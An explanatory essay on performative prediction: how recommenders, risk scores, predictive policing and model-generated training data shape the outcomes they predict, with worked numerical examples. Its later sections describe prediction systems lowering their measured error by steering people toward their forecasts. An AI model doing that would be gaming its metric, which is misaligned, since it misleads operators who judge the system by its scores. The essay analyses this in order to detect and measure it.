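# Why provenance matters when an AI system predicts outcomes it may itself have caused

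## A correct prediction and a caused outcome are different things

Many AI systems predict what people will do or what will happen to them, and many of these systems also change what happens. A recommender estimates how likely a user is to click on each film, song or product, and uses those estimates to choose which ones a site displays. A hospital risk score estimates a patient's chance of dying, and a doctor who sees a high score may start a treatment because of it. In both cases, the system may have influenced the outcome it predicted. The provenance of an outcome is where it came from, which includes what the system showed or did beforehand and whether that affected the outcome.

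Suppose a recommender shows an item to 1,000 users and predicts that 60% of them will click, and 600 do. The site's operator withholds the recommendation from a comparable group of users chosen at random, and 45% of them reach the item anyway over the same period, through search or a friend's link. The prediction was exactly right, but judging by the second group, about 450 of the 1,000 users would have reached the item without the recommendation. The system therefore caused about 150 net clicks, a quarter of the 600.

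Exposure here means that a person sees a recommendation or, where a system advises professionals, that the decision-maker receives a prediction. Organic behaviour is what people would have done without the recommendation or prediction. A holdback is a randomly chosen group from whom the operator withholds the system's action in order to observe organic behaviour. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes a holdback at the music service Spotify, which randomly withholds recommendations in a small fraction of eligible cases.

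### Two potential outcomes, one observation

Statisticians describe such a case with two potential outcomes for each user. Y(1) is the outcome if the system recommends the item, and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. Each equals 1 if the user reaches the item and 0 otherwise. The effect of the recommendation on one user is Y(1) − Y(0), which is 1 if the recommendation brought the user to the item, 0 if it made no difference, and −1 if it kept the user from reaching it. The incremental effect is the average of this difference over all users, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. In the example it is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, or 15 extra clicks per hundred users.

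One of the 600, whom we can call Ana, saw the item and clicked, so her Y(1) is 1. Her Y(0) depends on what she would have done that evening if the item had not appeared, but it did appear. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. Holland (1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

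Withholding the item from Ana tomorrow doesn't solve the problem, because she will have already seen it. *Causality*, a textbook chapter by Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin, treats the same person at two different times as two different units for this kind of reason. Holland allows that repetition works for some things. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off may fairly claim to know both outcomes, but only if we assume the light was not already flickering by itself. A similar assumption is harder to make about people's interest in songs and films, which often changes on its own.

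The average effect can still be estimated because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], and the two averages can come from different people, as long as the groups are similar. Suppose the operator had skipped the holdback and compared the 1,000 users with those for whom the recommender had not selected the item. Those users would mostly have little interest in it. If only 10% of them reached it, the recommendation would appear to have added 500 clicks. Choosing the holdback at random prevents this because the selection doesn't depend on how interested users already were.

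The phrase "if the system does not act" also needs to be specified because, as Holland stresses, the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Without the item, the site might leave a blank space or show the next item on its list, and the two would give different values of Y(0). A hospital could likewise compare its risk score with no score or with an older one. In an example from Imbens and Rubin, the claim that a woman got a good job because she went to college is vague until someone says whether she would otherwise have joined the army or an artists' colony. Similarly, "the system caused 150 clicks" means that it produced 150 more than some stated alternative would have.

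### What a log can establish

The site's log might show that it displayed an item to Ana at 8:02 and that she clicked the recommendation at 8:03. Recorded provenance is this kind of record of what the system showed or did before the outcome, and all 600 clicks in the example have it. Causal provenance is whether the system's action made a difference, which for Ana means whether she would have failed to reach the item without it. A log can fully establish recorded provenance without establishing causal provenance.

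Everyday record-keeping tends to confuse correct predictions with caused outcomes. Spotify counts a stream as "attributed" to a recommendation if it begins within minutes or hours of exposure, according to Vlontzos and colleagues. The short window is meant to isolate streams that the recommendation plausibly caused. But a fan who checks an artist's new releases every week may well press play within that window, and would have done so without the recommendation. Records can also miss outcomes that a recommendation did cause. If a user scrolls past a recommended film, then remembers the title two days later and searches for it, the log attributes the visit to search.

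Better logs help, but *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that when predictions affect outcomes, recording each prediction next to its outcome is generally not enough to recover that effect. If a system always gives the same prediction to people with the same characteristics, the records contain no similar people with different predictions to compare.

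Even a perfect holdback measures only the recommendation's net effect. The figure of 150 clicks is the number of users the recommendation brought in minus the number it put off, so more than 150 of the 600 clicks may have depended on it. The table sorts the 1,000 users by their two potential outcomes, under different assumptions about how many the recommendation put off.

| Kind of user | Y(1) | Y(0) | Nobody put off | 100 put off | 400 put off |
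|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the item only if shown it | 1 | 0 | 150 | 250 | 550 |
| Reaches it either way | 1 | 1 | 450 | 350 | 50 |
| Never reaches it | 0 | 0 | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Reaches it only if not shown it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 400 |

Each of the three mixtures yields 600 clicks with exposure and 450 visits without it, so an experiment that measures only those two rates can't distinguish them. The number of clicks that depended on exposure could be anywhere from 150 to 550.

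Tian and Pearl (2013) give the general formula in *Probabilities of Causation*. Their "probability of necessity" is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both did occur. When exposure is random, its lower limit here is (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60, or 25%. Its upper limit is 0.55 / 0.60, or about 92%, where 0.55 is the share of the holdback who never reached the item. The two rates alone cannot narrow this range. Getting a single figure requires assuming monotonicity, which here means that seeing the item never stops anyone from reaching it. That assumption is roughly believable for an ordinary recommendation, but the upper limit would require the item to put off 400 out of 1,000 users, which is not believable. The true figure is therefore probably near the bottom of the range.

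Courts face the same problem when one person falls ill after an exposure that makes many people ill. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required the exposure to at least double the risk, since a ratio above two guarantees a probability of necessity above one half. In the click example the ratio is 0.60 / 0.45, or about 1.33, which is below that threshold, but the probability of necessity might still be well above one half. Evidence about causal provenance is mostly about groups, so nobody can go through the 600 log entries and mark the ones that the recommender caused.

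### What calibration and discrimination measure

The usual ways of scoring a predictive system do not distinguish a correct prediction from an outcome the system caused. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a 2024 guidance paper, recommends that evaluators concentrate on two typical measures of accuracy, discrimination and calibration, along with a model's usefulness for decisions.

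A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When it gives people a 30% chance of some event, about 30% of them go on to experience it.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks people who have the outcome above people who don't. The standard measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who clicked had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the score ranks people no better than chance, and 1 means the ranking is perfect.

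Suppose the 1,000 users consist of 500 keen ones, for whom the recommender predicts an 80% click rate, and 500 lukewarm ones, for whom it predicts 40%. If 400 of the keen and 200 of the lukewarm users click, calibration is perfect at both levels and the AUC is about 0.71. If nobody in the holdback reaches the item, all 600 clicks depended on exposure. If 60% of the holdback reach it, the recommendation added nothing on balance. Calibration and AUC are the same in both cases because they are calculated only from the scores and the behaviour of people who saw the item, not from Y(0).

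A score that correctly ranks users by outcome can even rank them in reverse order of effect. Suppose 75% of keen users and 15% of lukewarm users in the holdback reach the item by themselves, so the average is still 45%. Showing the item to the 500 keen users then adds 25 net clicks, and showing it to the 500 lukewarm users adds 125. A recommender built to maximize logged clicks would pick the keen half, where showing the item makes the least difference.

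Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, showed the same reversal in simulated medical data. They generated 1,000 patients and randomly assigned each to a treatment or a control. Because the data were simulated, they knew how much each patient would benefit from treatment, which nobody knows about a real patient. They then fitted two simple models. The model that explained more of the variation in outcomes (33%, against 26% for the other) explained less of the variation in treatment benefit (32%, against 95%). That model missed how one patient characteristic changed the treatment's effect. They chose both models to illustrate the point, so the result shows that such a reversal can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

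### Self-fulfilling prophecies

The sociologist Robert Merton gave this worry its familiar name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), long before recommenders existed. He tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. He contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no influence on its orbit. He also observes that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. In a footnote, he mentions the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that it fails to come true. This is now more commonly called a self-negating prediction, and an example is a risk score that leads doctors to save the patient.

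Merton's definition requires the prophecy to be false at the start. That fits a rumour that a solvent bank is failing, but not the 60% forecast, which was a sound estimate of what users would do if they saw the item. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, drops this requirement and asks whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome, which is the same comparison as between Y(1) and Y(0). For example, a teacher who believes that a pupil is gifted may teach her better, and the pupil may do well. The prophecy has fulfilled itself if she would have done worse under a teacher who thought her mediocre. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved think the belief merely reflects the facts, an understandable mistake because beliefs often do.

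The mistake matters when somebody has to make a decision, such as judging how good the system is. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, observe that standard methods for reducing prediction error treat outcomes as fixed, but a platform can also reduce its error by pushing people towards what it predicted. A customer comparing two such systems might then pay for influence, thinking it was predictive skill. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not claim to have caught a platform doing this.

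The error in assigning credit is simpler. A seller who pays a commission on each of the 600 clicks pays for four clicks for every net click gained. In practice, the size of the overpayment depends on how many customers would have come anyway.

Retraining can compound the error, because the system's next version learns from outcomes that the current version helped to produce. *Foresight for Predictions*, a short blog post by Warmerdam (2019), describes the simplest feedback loop, in which people click on what a recommender shows them and the recommender then shows it more because of those clicks. Warmerdam's claim that any rise in a model's accuracy after deployment is probably a sign of such a loop is too strong, since more data can also raise accuracy. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give an example from lending, in which a bank predicts that certain borrowers will default and charges them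 higher interest, which makes default more likely. A new model trained on those records learns that such people are bad risks. If the bank later offers them lower interest, some of them repay, and the pattern in the old records no longer holds.

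## How predictions get into the outcomes and the training data

In the lending example, the bank's prediction changes who defaults, and the bank then trains its next model on those defaults. Predictions can also enter data by other routes, including one that doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

### Five routes

Predictions affect outcomes and training data most directly by determining what the user sees, as with Ana's click. The recommender scores items using her viewing history, the site displays the highest-scoring item, and the log records her response to it.

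A prediction can also change an outcome without reaching the person it is about. For example, a high risk score based on a patient's test results might lead a doctor to give her a treatment that saves her life. The hospital's records then show a high predicted risk for a patient who survived.

Some responses to a prediction become inputs to the next one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a large Chinese short-video platform whose recommender scores videos partly by the user's embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the tastes implied by past viewing. Suppose the platform shows Ana a comedy clip and she watches it to the end. Once the platform updates her embedding, comedy clips get higher scores and she sees more of them, even if the scoring formula stays the same. Similarly, if yesterday's risk score led a doctor to lower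 a patient's blood pressure, today's score uses the lower reading.

Retraining spreads the effect to other people. The operator trains a new model on last month's records to predict a label, "clicked" or "did not click", from each user's features. If the site displayed a film prominently, some users clicked because of that placement. The new model learns to associate those clicks with the features of users like Ana, so it predicts a higher chance of clicking for Ben, who resembles Ana and has never seen the film.

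In all of these cases the system's output changed what somebody did, so the prediction was performative, meaning it changed the distribution of the outcome it predicted. A system can also distort its data by determining which outcomes anyone records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that a hiring algorithm gets feedback only on the people the employer hired. A rejected applicant with a low score might have been excellent at the job, but the employer never finds out. The next version of the algorithm trains on data that omit her, though every label in those data may be correct.

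### Recording crime where the patrols go

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Residents report some crimes, and officers discover others on patrol. Officers can only discover crimes where they patrol, so the software's output determines where part of its future data comes from.

Ensign and colleagues model this with an urn. Suppose a city has two districts, A and B, with equal crime, so a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each morning someone draws a ball, and the city's only patrol goes to the district of that colour. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the patrol finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it.

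Suppose the city starts with 6 recorded crimes in A and 4 in B, perhaps because a previous police chief preferred to patrol A. The patrol has a 60% chance of going to A, and because A and B have equal crime, the next discovered crime has a 60% chance of coming from A. If it does, A's share of the record rises to 7 out of 11, or 64%. If it comes from B, A's share falls to 6 out of 11, or 55%. Weighted by their chances, these two results average exactly 60%, so the record does not tend towards the true share of 50%. The new crimes look like confirmation of the old split to anyone checking the predictions.

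In the long run A's share settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution (a family of probability distributions on the range from 0 to 1) whose parameters are the two starting counts. If the city starts with one recorded crime in each district, every final share is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one district gets more than three quarters of the patrols. If it starts with 60 and 40, A's final share is typically within about five percentage points of 60%, and there is only about a 2% chance that it is less than half. A longer biased record makes the error more stable. If the police instead chose a district by a fair coin toss each day, the record would converge on equal crime in the two districts.

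Now suppose crime rates are unequal, and a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols allocated in proportion to crime, which would give B about 52% of them. They prove that B's share goes to 100% instead, because however the patrols are split, B supplies a slightly larger share of new records than of old ones.

But this result describes an infinitely long run. A rough calculation from the same rule suggests that a city starting with 100 records in each district would need trillions more records before B had 90% of them. With crime rates this close, the starting record matters far more in practice than the eventual runaway.

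The runaway happens much faster when the crime rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Within 1,000 simulated days, the model converged on sending every patrol to the first area, which should have received 56.7% of them.

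Their correction discards some discovered crimes. When a patrol finds a crime, someone draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two colours differ. A crime found in a heavily patrolled district is therefore less likely to be recorded. For simplicity, the table keeps the split fixed at 60:40 over 1,000 patrol days, with a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district.

| District | Patrol days | Crimes found | Chance of keeping each | Records added |
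|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| B | 400 | 40 | 60% | 24 |

A and B now add new records at equal rates, matching their equal crime rates, and over time these records move the split towards 50:50. In general, if A's share of patrols is x, the chance of adding a crime from A is x × λ_A × (1 − x), where λ_A is the chance of finding a crime there. For B it is (1 − x) × λ_B × x. Both contain x × (1 − x), so the ratio of new records from A and B matches the ratio of their crime rates.

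Crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols, so including them weakens the feedback loop. Suppose crime is twice as common in district B as in district A, and the software gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight. A should get 33% of the patrols, but in the urn model its share settles at about 27%. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, A gets 46.4% when it should get 47.6%. The error is larger when the districts differ more, which is also when a prediction would be most useful.

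The correction is applied to the data before they reach the software, so a police force could use it with a commercial product without access to the code. Ensign and colleagues tested it with PredPol, a widely used system, in 300 simulated year-long runs. The correction kept the allocation around the right share, though with a lot of noise, whereas the uncorrected allocation varied wildly from run to run.

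The method requires a record of the chance that the patrol would go to each district, and some patrols in both. If B never gets a visit, no adjustment to the records from A can reveal B's crime rate. The method also assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers in A search more people per visit, the corrected record will converge on the wrong answer. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail without this assumption. Their results show how such a loop can arise, but don't measure whether one has occurred in any real police force.

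### Recommenders retrained on their own data

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes an early simulation of recommenders that learn from behaviour they have already influenced. Each of the 100 simulated users gets a fixed benefit, or utility, from each item and knows on average 98% of it in advance. In every round, each user picks one new item based on its known utility and its place in the list. An item in tenth place must be more than six times as appealing as the item in first place for the user to prefer it.

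They tested four common kinds of recommender, which rank items by overall popularity, by the items' attributes, by what a user's friends chose, or by patterns in everybody's past choices (matrix factorization). For comparison, they added one that ranks items at random and an ideal one that ranks them by true utility. In one version of the experiment, they trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, and watched what users did for another 50. In the other, they trained each recommender after ten rounds and retrained it in each of the remaining 90, using all the behaviour so far.

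Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users had become with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. If two people have each watched ten films, with five in common, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. The researchers paired each user with the one the recommender represented as most similar and calculated the pair's index. They then subtracted the index the same pair had under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should overlap somewhat even when a recommender serves them perfectly. If the ideal figure was 0.20, the excess in this example was 0.13.

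When Chaney and colleagues trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one pushed similarity above the ideal, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. The same happened when they paired users at random, with the popularity recommender making users most alike and the attribute-based one least.

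Users whose utility fell furthest below the ideal were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most, because a model that summarizes everyone with a few numbers represents them badly. This is plausible, but the result is a correlation across simulated users. A poor representation could both lower someone's utility and push them towards their neighbour's choices, even if the similarity itself did no harm.

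They also warn about testing new recommenders on old logs. If the previous system promoted popular films, its log will contain many clicks on those films, and a new recommender that also favours popular films will predict the clicks well. Its accuracy score will be high partly because it resembles the system that produced the data.

### What later simulations found about diversity

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic data than earlier simulations and found a more complicated pattern. It started from real Amazon purchase histories and periodically retrained several recommenders on simulated purchases. Individual shoppers' purchases became more diverse, while purchases across all shoppers became more concentrated on a few popular products. Both can happen if a recommender introduces everyone to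 the same new products. Some recommenders also made shoppers more alike over time, while others preserved their differences.

The same group revised this account in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They simulated two years of monthly retraining for eight recommenders, using data from Amazon and the music site Last.fm, and varied the adoption rate from 0 to 100%. The adoption rate is the chance that a user picks from the recommendations instead of choosing independently.

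Barlacchi and colleagues measure diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when it is concentrated on a few. At the end of the two years, individual listening on Last.fm was clearly more even at higher adoption rates. On Amazon the differences were small, and for some recommenders evenness was lowest at intermediate adoption rates. But within each simulation, individual consumption became less even over time at every adoption rate, and they conclude that the apparent gain in diversity is illusory.

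That conclusion seems too strong. Individual diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed the recommender. The recommender can't have caused that fall, so it may not be the main cause of the similar falls at other rates. A more likely explanation is how the simulated users choose for themselves. They pick from a set of items of which 40% are currently popular and 40% are their own past favourites, and the simulation keeps updating both. That could narrow their choices without any recommendations.

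The run with zero adoption serves as a holdback. Comparing the other runs with it at the same date isolates the recommender's effect, which is favourable on Last.fm.

The definition of diversity also matters. The individual Gini coefficient covers only the items a user has consumed, so a person who buys only coffee scores 0, the same as someone who buys a hundred different products once each. Barlacchi and colleagues note that for one recommender on Last.fm, the improvement came from users spreading their listening more evenly over artists they already played, with little exploration of new ones.

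For consumption across all users, the 2026 simulations support the earlier worry on Amazon but much less on Last.fm. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient on Amazon rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the average similarity between Amazon users. On Last.fm, full adoption raised similarity by at most about 15%, and ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to a user's past choices, slightly lowered it.

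These results are evidence against any general rule that retrained recommenders make people more alike. They don't directly contradict Chaney and colleagues, who compared users' similarity with what it would be under ideal recommendations, while Barlacchi and colleagues compared it with what it would be without recommendations. A recommender could leave users less alike than they would be with no recommendations but more alike than they would be with ideal ones.

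### What simulations cannot show about real platforms

Every simulation of this kind has to assume how people respond to recommendations, and that assumption can determine the result. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, simulated a user whose interest in an item rises slightly after each click and falls slightly each time the user sees the item and ignores it. The user's interests kept growing more extreme even with random noise added to the user's behaviour. They also did so when the recommender picked items at random, although more slowly. When the user was instead given some chance of losing interest and starting afresh, the growth had a limit. Whether interests grow without limit therefore depends on how often real people lose interest, which only data about real people can show.

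Other assumptions rule out some results in advance. The users in Chaney and colleagues' simulation have fixed tastes, so the simulation can show recommendations changing what people choose but not what they like.

Researchers have trouble replacing these assumptions with facts. Platforms restrict outside experiments, and the experiments that take place are often short and hard to repeat. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues add in *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) that the available data typically record what users chose but not what the platform had recommended to them. Outsiders also don't know how often platforms retrain their models. Studying the whole loop would require data on the recommendations, users' reactions and the retraining that followed, in every cycle. Without such data, a simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern, but not how much of the pattern on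 a particular platform comes from that mechanism.

### A field experiment on a live recommender

Luo and colleagues had some of this evidence. The platform they studied has over 400 million daily users, and in spring 2022 it ran a campaign against late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking score of these videos for the treated users until one had appeared in their feed. The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May, and the researchers compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 from the control group.

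The campaign backfired. During that week, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group, so these averages include many treated users who never got one. For users who received a reminder because of the boost, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% and total use by 13.5%. To get these estimates, they assume that being in the treatment group changed people's behaviour only by making them more likely to receive a reminder.

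Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Total use stayed nearly 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer statistically detectable.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to a form of selective recording. The recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users who would have liked them, so it had little data about their interest. The campaign put such a video in their feeds, they responded well, and the recommender began showing them related content. If this is right, a feedback loop can widen what people see as well as narrow it, provided something outside the loop first changes what the system shows.

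The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher in relative terms in the treatment group's feeds than in the control group's, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content gained the most. Live-stream viewing, which the boosted feed ranking did not cover, did not change, which counts against the idea that the campaign simply made people like the app more.

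But the researchers could not observe the recommender's updates, so they had to infer its learning from these patterns. Celebrity content gained only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than gaming, which is odd if the recommender had mainly discovered an interest in celebrities. The recommender's scores also depend on the time of day, so people who had got into the habit of staying up later might see more gaming videos even if the recommender had learned nothing about them. Luo and colleagues also report larger changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups with different prior exposure were not statistically significant.

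Random assignment gives good evidence that the boost increased use of the app, whichever explanation is right. The estimate may be too low, because the platform trains its recommender on data from all users together, so the treated users' behaviour could also have changed what the control group saw.

The delay matters as much for provenance as the size of the effect does. When a treated user watched a gaming video in June, the log might record that the recommender had shown it, but a log of that one recommendation would not show that a sleep reminder in May had helped cause it.

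### Text written by a model as training data

Language models have a similar loop. A model learns from text that people wrote and then generates new text, which people publish online. The developer of a later model collects this text along with other training data, so the later model partly learns to predict the earlier model's output.

Whether this makes later models worse depends partly on what happens to the human text, as a variant of the urn shows. Suppose a rare expression appears in 1 out of every 100 human texts, and a model reproduces that frequency without bias. If the model writes 100 new texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression. If so, a model trained only on those texts has no example of it. Repeating the process removes more and more rare expressions, because they can disappear by chance and later models have no human text from which to relearn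 them.

If developers keep the old texts and add the new ones, the process is the same as in the original policing urn. The expression's share drifts at first and then settles, and a large initial collection of human text keeps it close to where it began. A steady supply of new human text works better, because it pulls the share back towards the human frequency. In this simple model, even a small supply eventually brings the share back, although the pull is weaker when most of the new text is AI-generated.

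Real models copy with bias, which makes the conditions stricter. If a model uses common expressions even more often than people do, each round of its text makes rare ones rarer. Keeping the old texts then only slows the decline, and a steady supply of human text leaves rare expressions at some level below their frequency in human writing. People can also counteract the loop by checking what a model writes and publishing only the good parts, because their judgement adds information the model did not have. The urn leaves out most of what a language model learns, so we can use it to identify these conditions but not to predict how much quality a particular model would lose.

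## Two ways to score well: predicting and steering

When a system's predictions change its own data, it can improve its score in two ways. It can predict outcomes more accurately, or it can steer, changing the outcomes so that its predictions score better.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a weekly forecast, θ, of the probability that the local shop will run out of flour. A higher forecast makes more people stock up, so the shop runs out with probability 0.3 + 0.5θ, which is 30% if the newspaper publishes 0 and 80% if it publishes 1. The newspaper scores itself by squared error, (y − θ)², where y is 1 if the shop runs out and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

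Only one forecast matches the shortage rate it produces. Solving θ = 0.3 + 0.5θ gives θ = 0.6. With that forecast, the shop runs out of flour in 60% of weeks, with an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and has flour in the other 40%, with an error of 0.6² = 0.36. The average error is 0.24.

If the newspaper publishes 1.0 instead, the shop runs out in 80% of weeks. The error is 0 in those weeks and 1 in the rest, so the average error is 0.20. The forecast is too high by 0.2, but it improves the newspaper's score because it makes shortages more common.

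The expected error is p(1 − p) + (p − θ)², where p is the shortage rate and θ is the forecast. The first term measures how unpredictable shortages are. It is highest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. The second term measures how far the forecast is from the actual rate.

| Published forecast θ | Shortage rate p | p(1 − p) | (p − θ)² | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
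| 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The total simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1θ, so a higher forecast always scores better. As the forecast rises above 0.6, it moves further from the actual probability of a shortage, but shortages become predictable enough to more than make up for this.

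Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so an honest probability gets the best expected score as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If the shop ran out in 60% of weeks whatever the newspaper published, a forecast of 0.6 would have an expected squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for a forecast of 1.0. The rule stops rewarding honesty here only because people react to the forecast.

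### Stable and optimal models

Juan Perdomo and three co-authors gave this problem a general form in 2020 and named it performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, two of those co-authors, survey the work that followed. In the general version, θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in a model, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. The function D is called the distribution map. If z is one record drawn from that data and ℓ(θ; z) is the model's error on it, the model's performative risk is

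PR(θ) = E over z from D(θ) of ℓ(θ; z).

The model appears twice in this formula because it makes the predictions and also affects the data that test them. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every model.

Features in the data can change as well as outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a family that buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books in a home to predict a student's success.

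A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first model produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's error on the data it would itself produce. In the flour example, 0.6 is stable and 1.0 is optimal.

An operator can check stability by fitting the best model to the data it already has and seeing whether that model beats the current one. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that optimality is much harder to check, because it depends on how people would respond to models that nobody has used. A newspaper that publishes 0.6 sees shortages in 60% of weeks, and on those records a forecast of 1.0 would have scored poorly, with an error of 0.40. The newspaper can't tell from those records that publishing 1.0 would lower the error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers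 for this reason.

Retraining often leads to a stable model. If the newspaper first publishes a forecast of 0, shortages occur in 30% of weeks, so it changes its forecast to 0.3. Shortages then rise to 45%, so it publishes 0.45, and then 0.525. Each round halves the remaining distance to 0.6.

Perdomo and his co-authors proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if people respond mildly enough to the model. The proof also requires the error to have one clear minimum, with a slope that changes only gradually as the data change. The response is mild enough when εβ/γ < 1, where ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β is how strongly the slope of the error responds to a change in the data, and γ is how sharply the error curves around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.5 in the flour example.

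A stronger response can prevent convergence. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a traffic jam, so that a forecast of θ leads to a jam with probability 1 − θ. If the app publishes 0.2, jams occur on 80% of days, and after retraining it publishes 0.8. Jams then occur on 20% of days, so the next retraining returns the forecast to 0.2. A forecast of 0.5 would be stable, but retraining never reaches it because the forecast keeps alternating between 0.2 and 0.8.

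The theorem also assumes that the operator sees everyone's outcome, but an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted people's outcomes can undermine the guarantee of convergence. The basic theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data whenever an operator uses it. But past events can still affect users, as the sleep reminders showed, and later versions of the theory allow for this.

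### What a rise in accuracy can mean

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate learning from steering by comparing a new model, θ, with the model already in use, φ. They write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the new model's error on data from the old one, and split the performative risk into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the plus sign measures how well the new model fits existing patterns, so reducing it is learning. The term in square brackets is the change in error caused by the new model's effect on the data. If this term is negative, the new model has lowered its error by steering.

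Suppose the newspaper raises its forecast from 0.6 to 1.0. On the old data, the new forecast has an error of 0.40, which is 0.16 worse than the old forecast's 0.24. Publishing the new forecast makes shortages more common, which lowers its error by 0.20, for a net improvement of 0.04. The newspaper's forecasts now describe the shortage rate less accurately, but a reader who saw only the error fall from 0.24 to 0.20 would probably conclude that the newspaper had become better at forecasting.

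An operator can partly check for this by testing a new model on data from before its release. If the improvement shows up in that data, it comes from a better fit to existing patterns. If it appears only after release, steering may be the cause, but so may anything else that changed at the same time, such as a poor harvest that made shortages easier to predict.

Old data also reflect the old model's influence. Suppose the newspaper has been publishing a forecast of 1.0 and corrects it to the observed rate of 0.8. On the old records, the correction lowers the error from 0.20 to 0.16. After publication, though, fewer people stock up, shortages fall to 70% of weeks, and the error rises to 0.22. The corrected forecast did well on the old records because the old forecast had made shortages that common. A good fit to existing data therefore doesn't show that a model can predict organic behaviour.

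Steering can happen without anyone intending it. Retraining on the latest data moves the newspaper's forecast towards 0.6, whereas a learning method that tries various forecasts and keeps the ones that score best after publication would move it towards 1.0. The possible gain from steering also depends on what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call performative power, which is how much a platform can change people's behaviour through its predictions.

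### Forecasts that come true after publication

A published forecast can be right even if it changes the outcome. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes economic activity and so invalidates itself. In 1954, Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, showed that this does not follow. At least one forecast will come true after publication if the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that it doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes.

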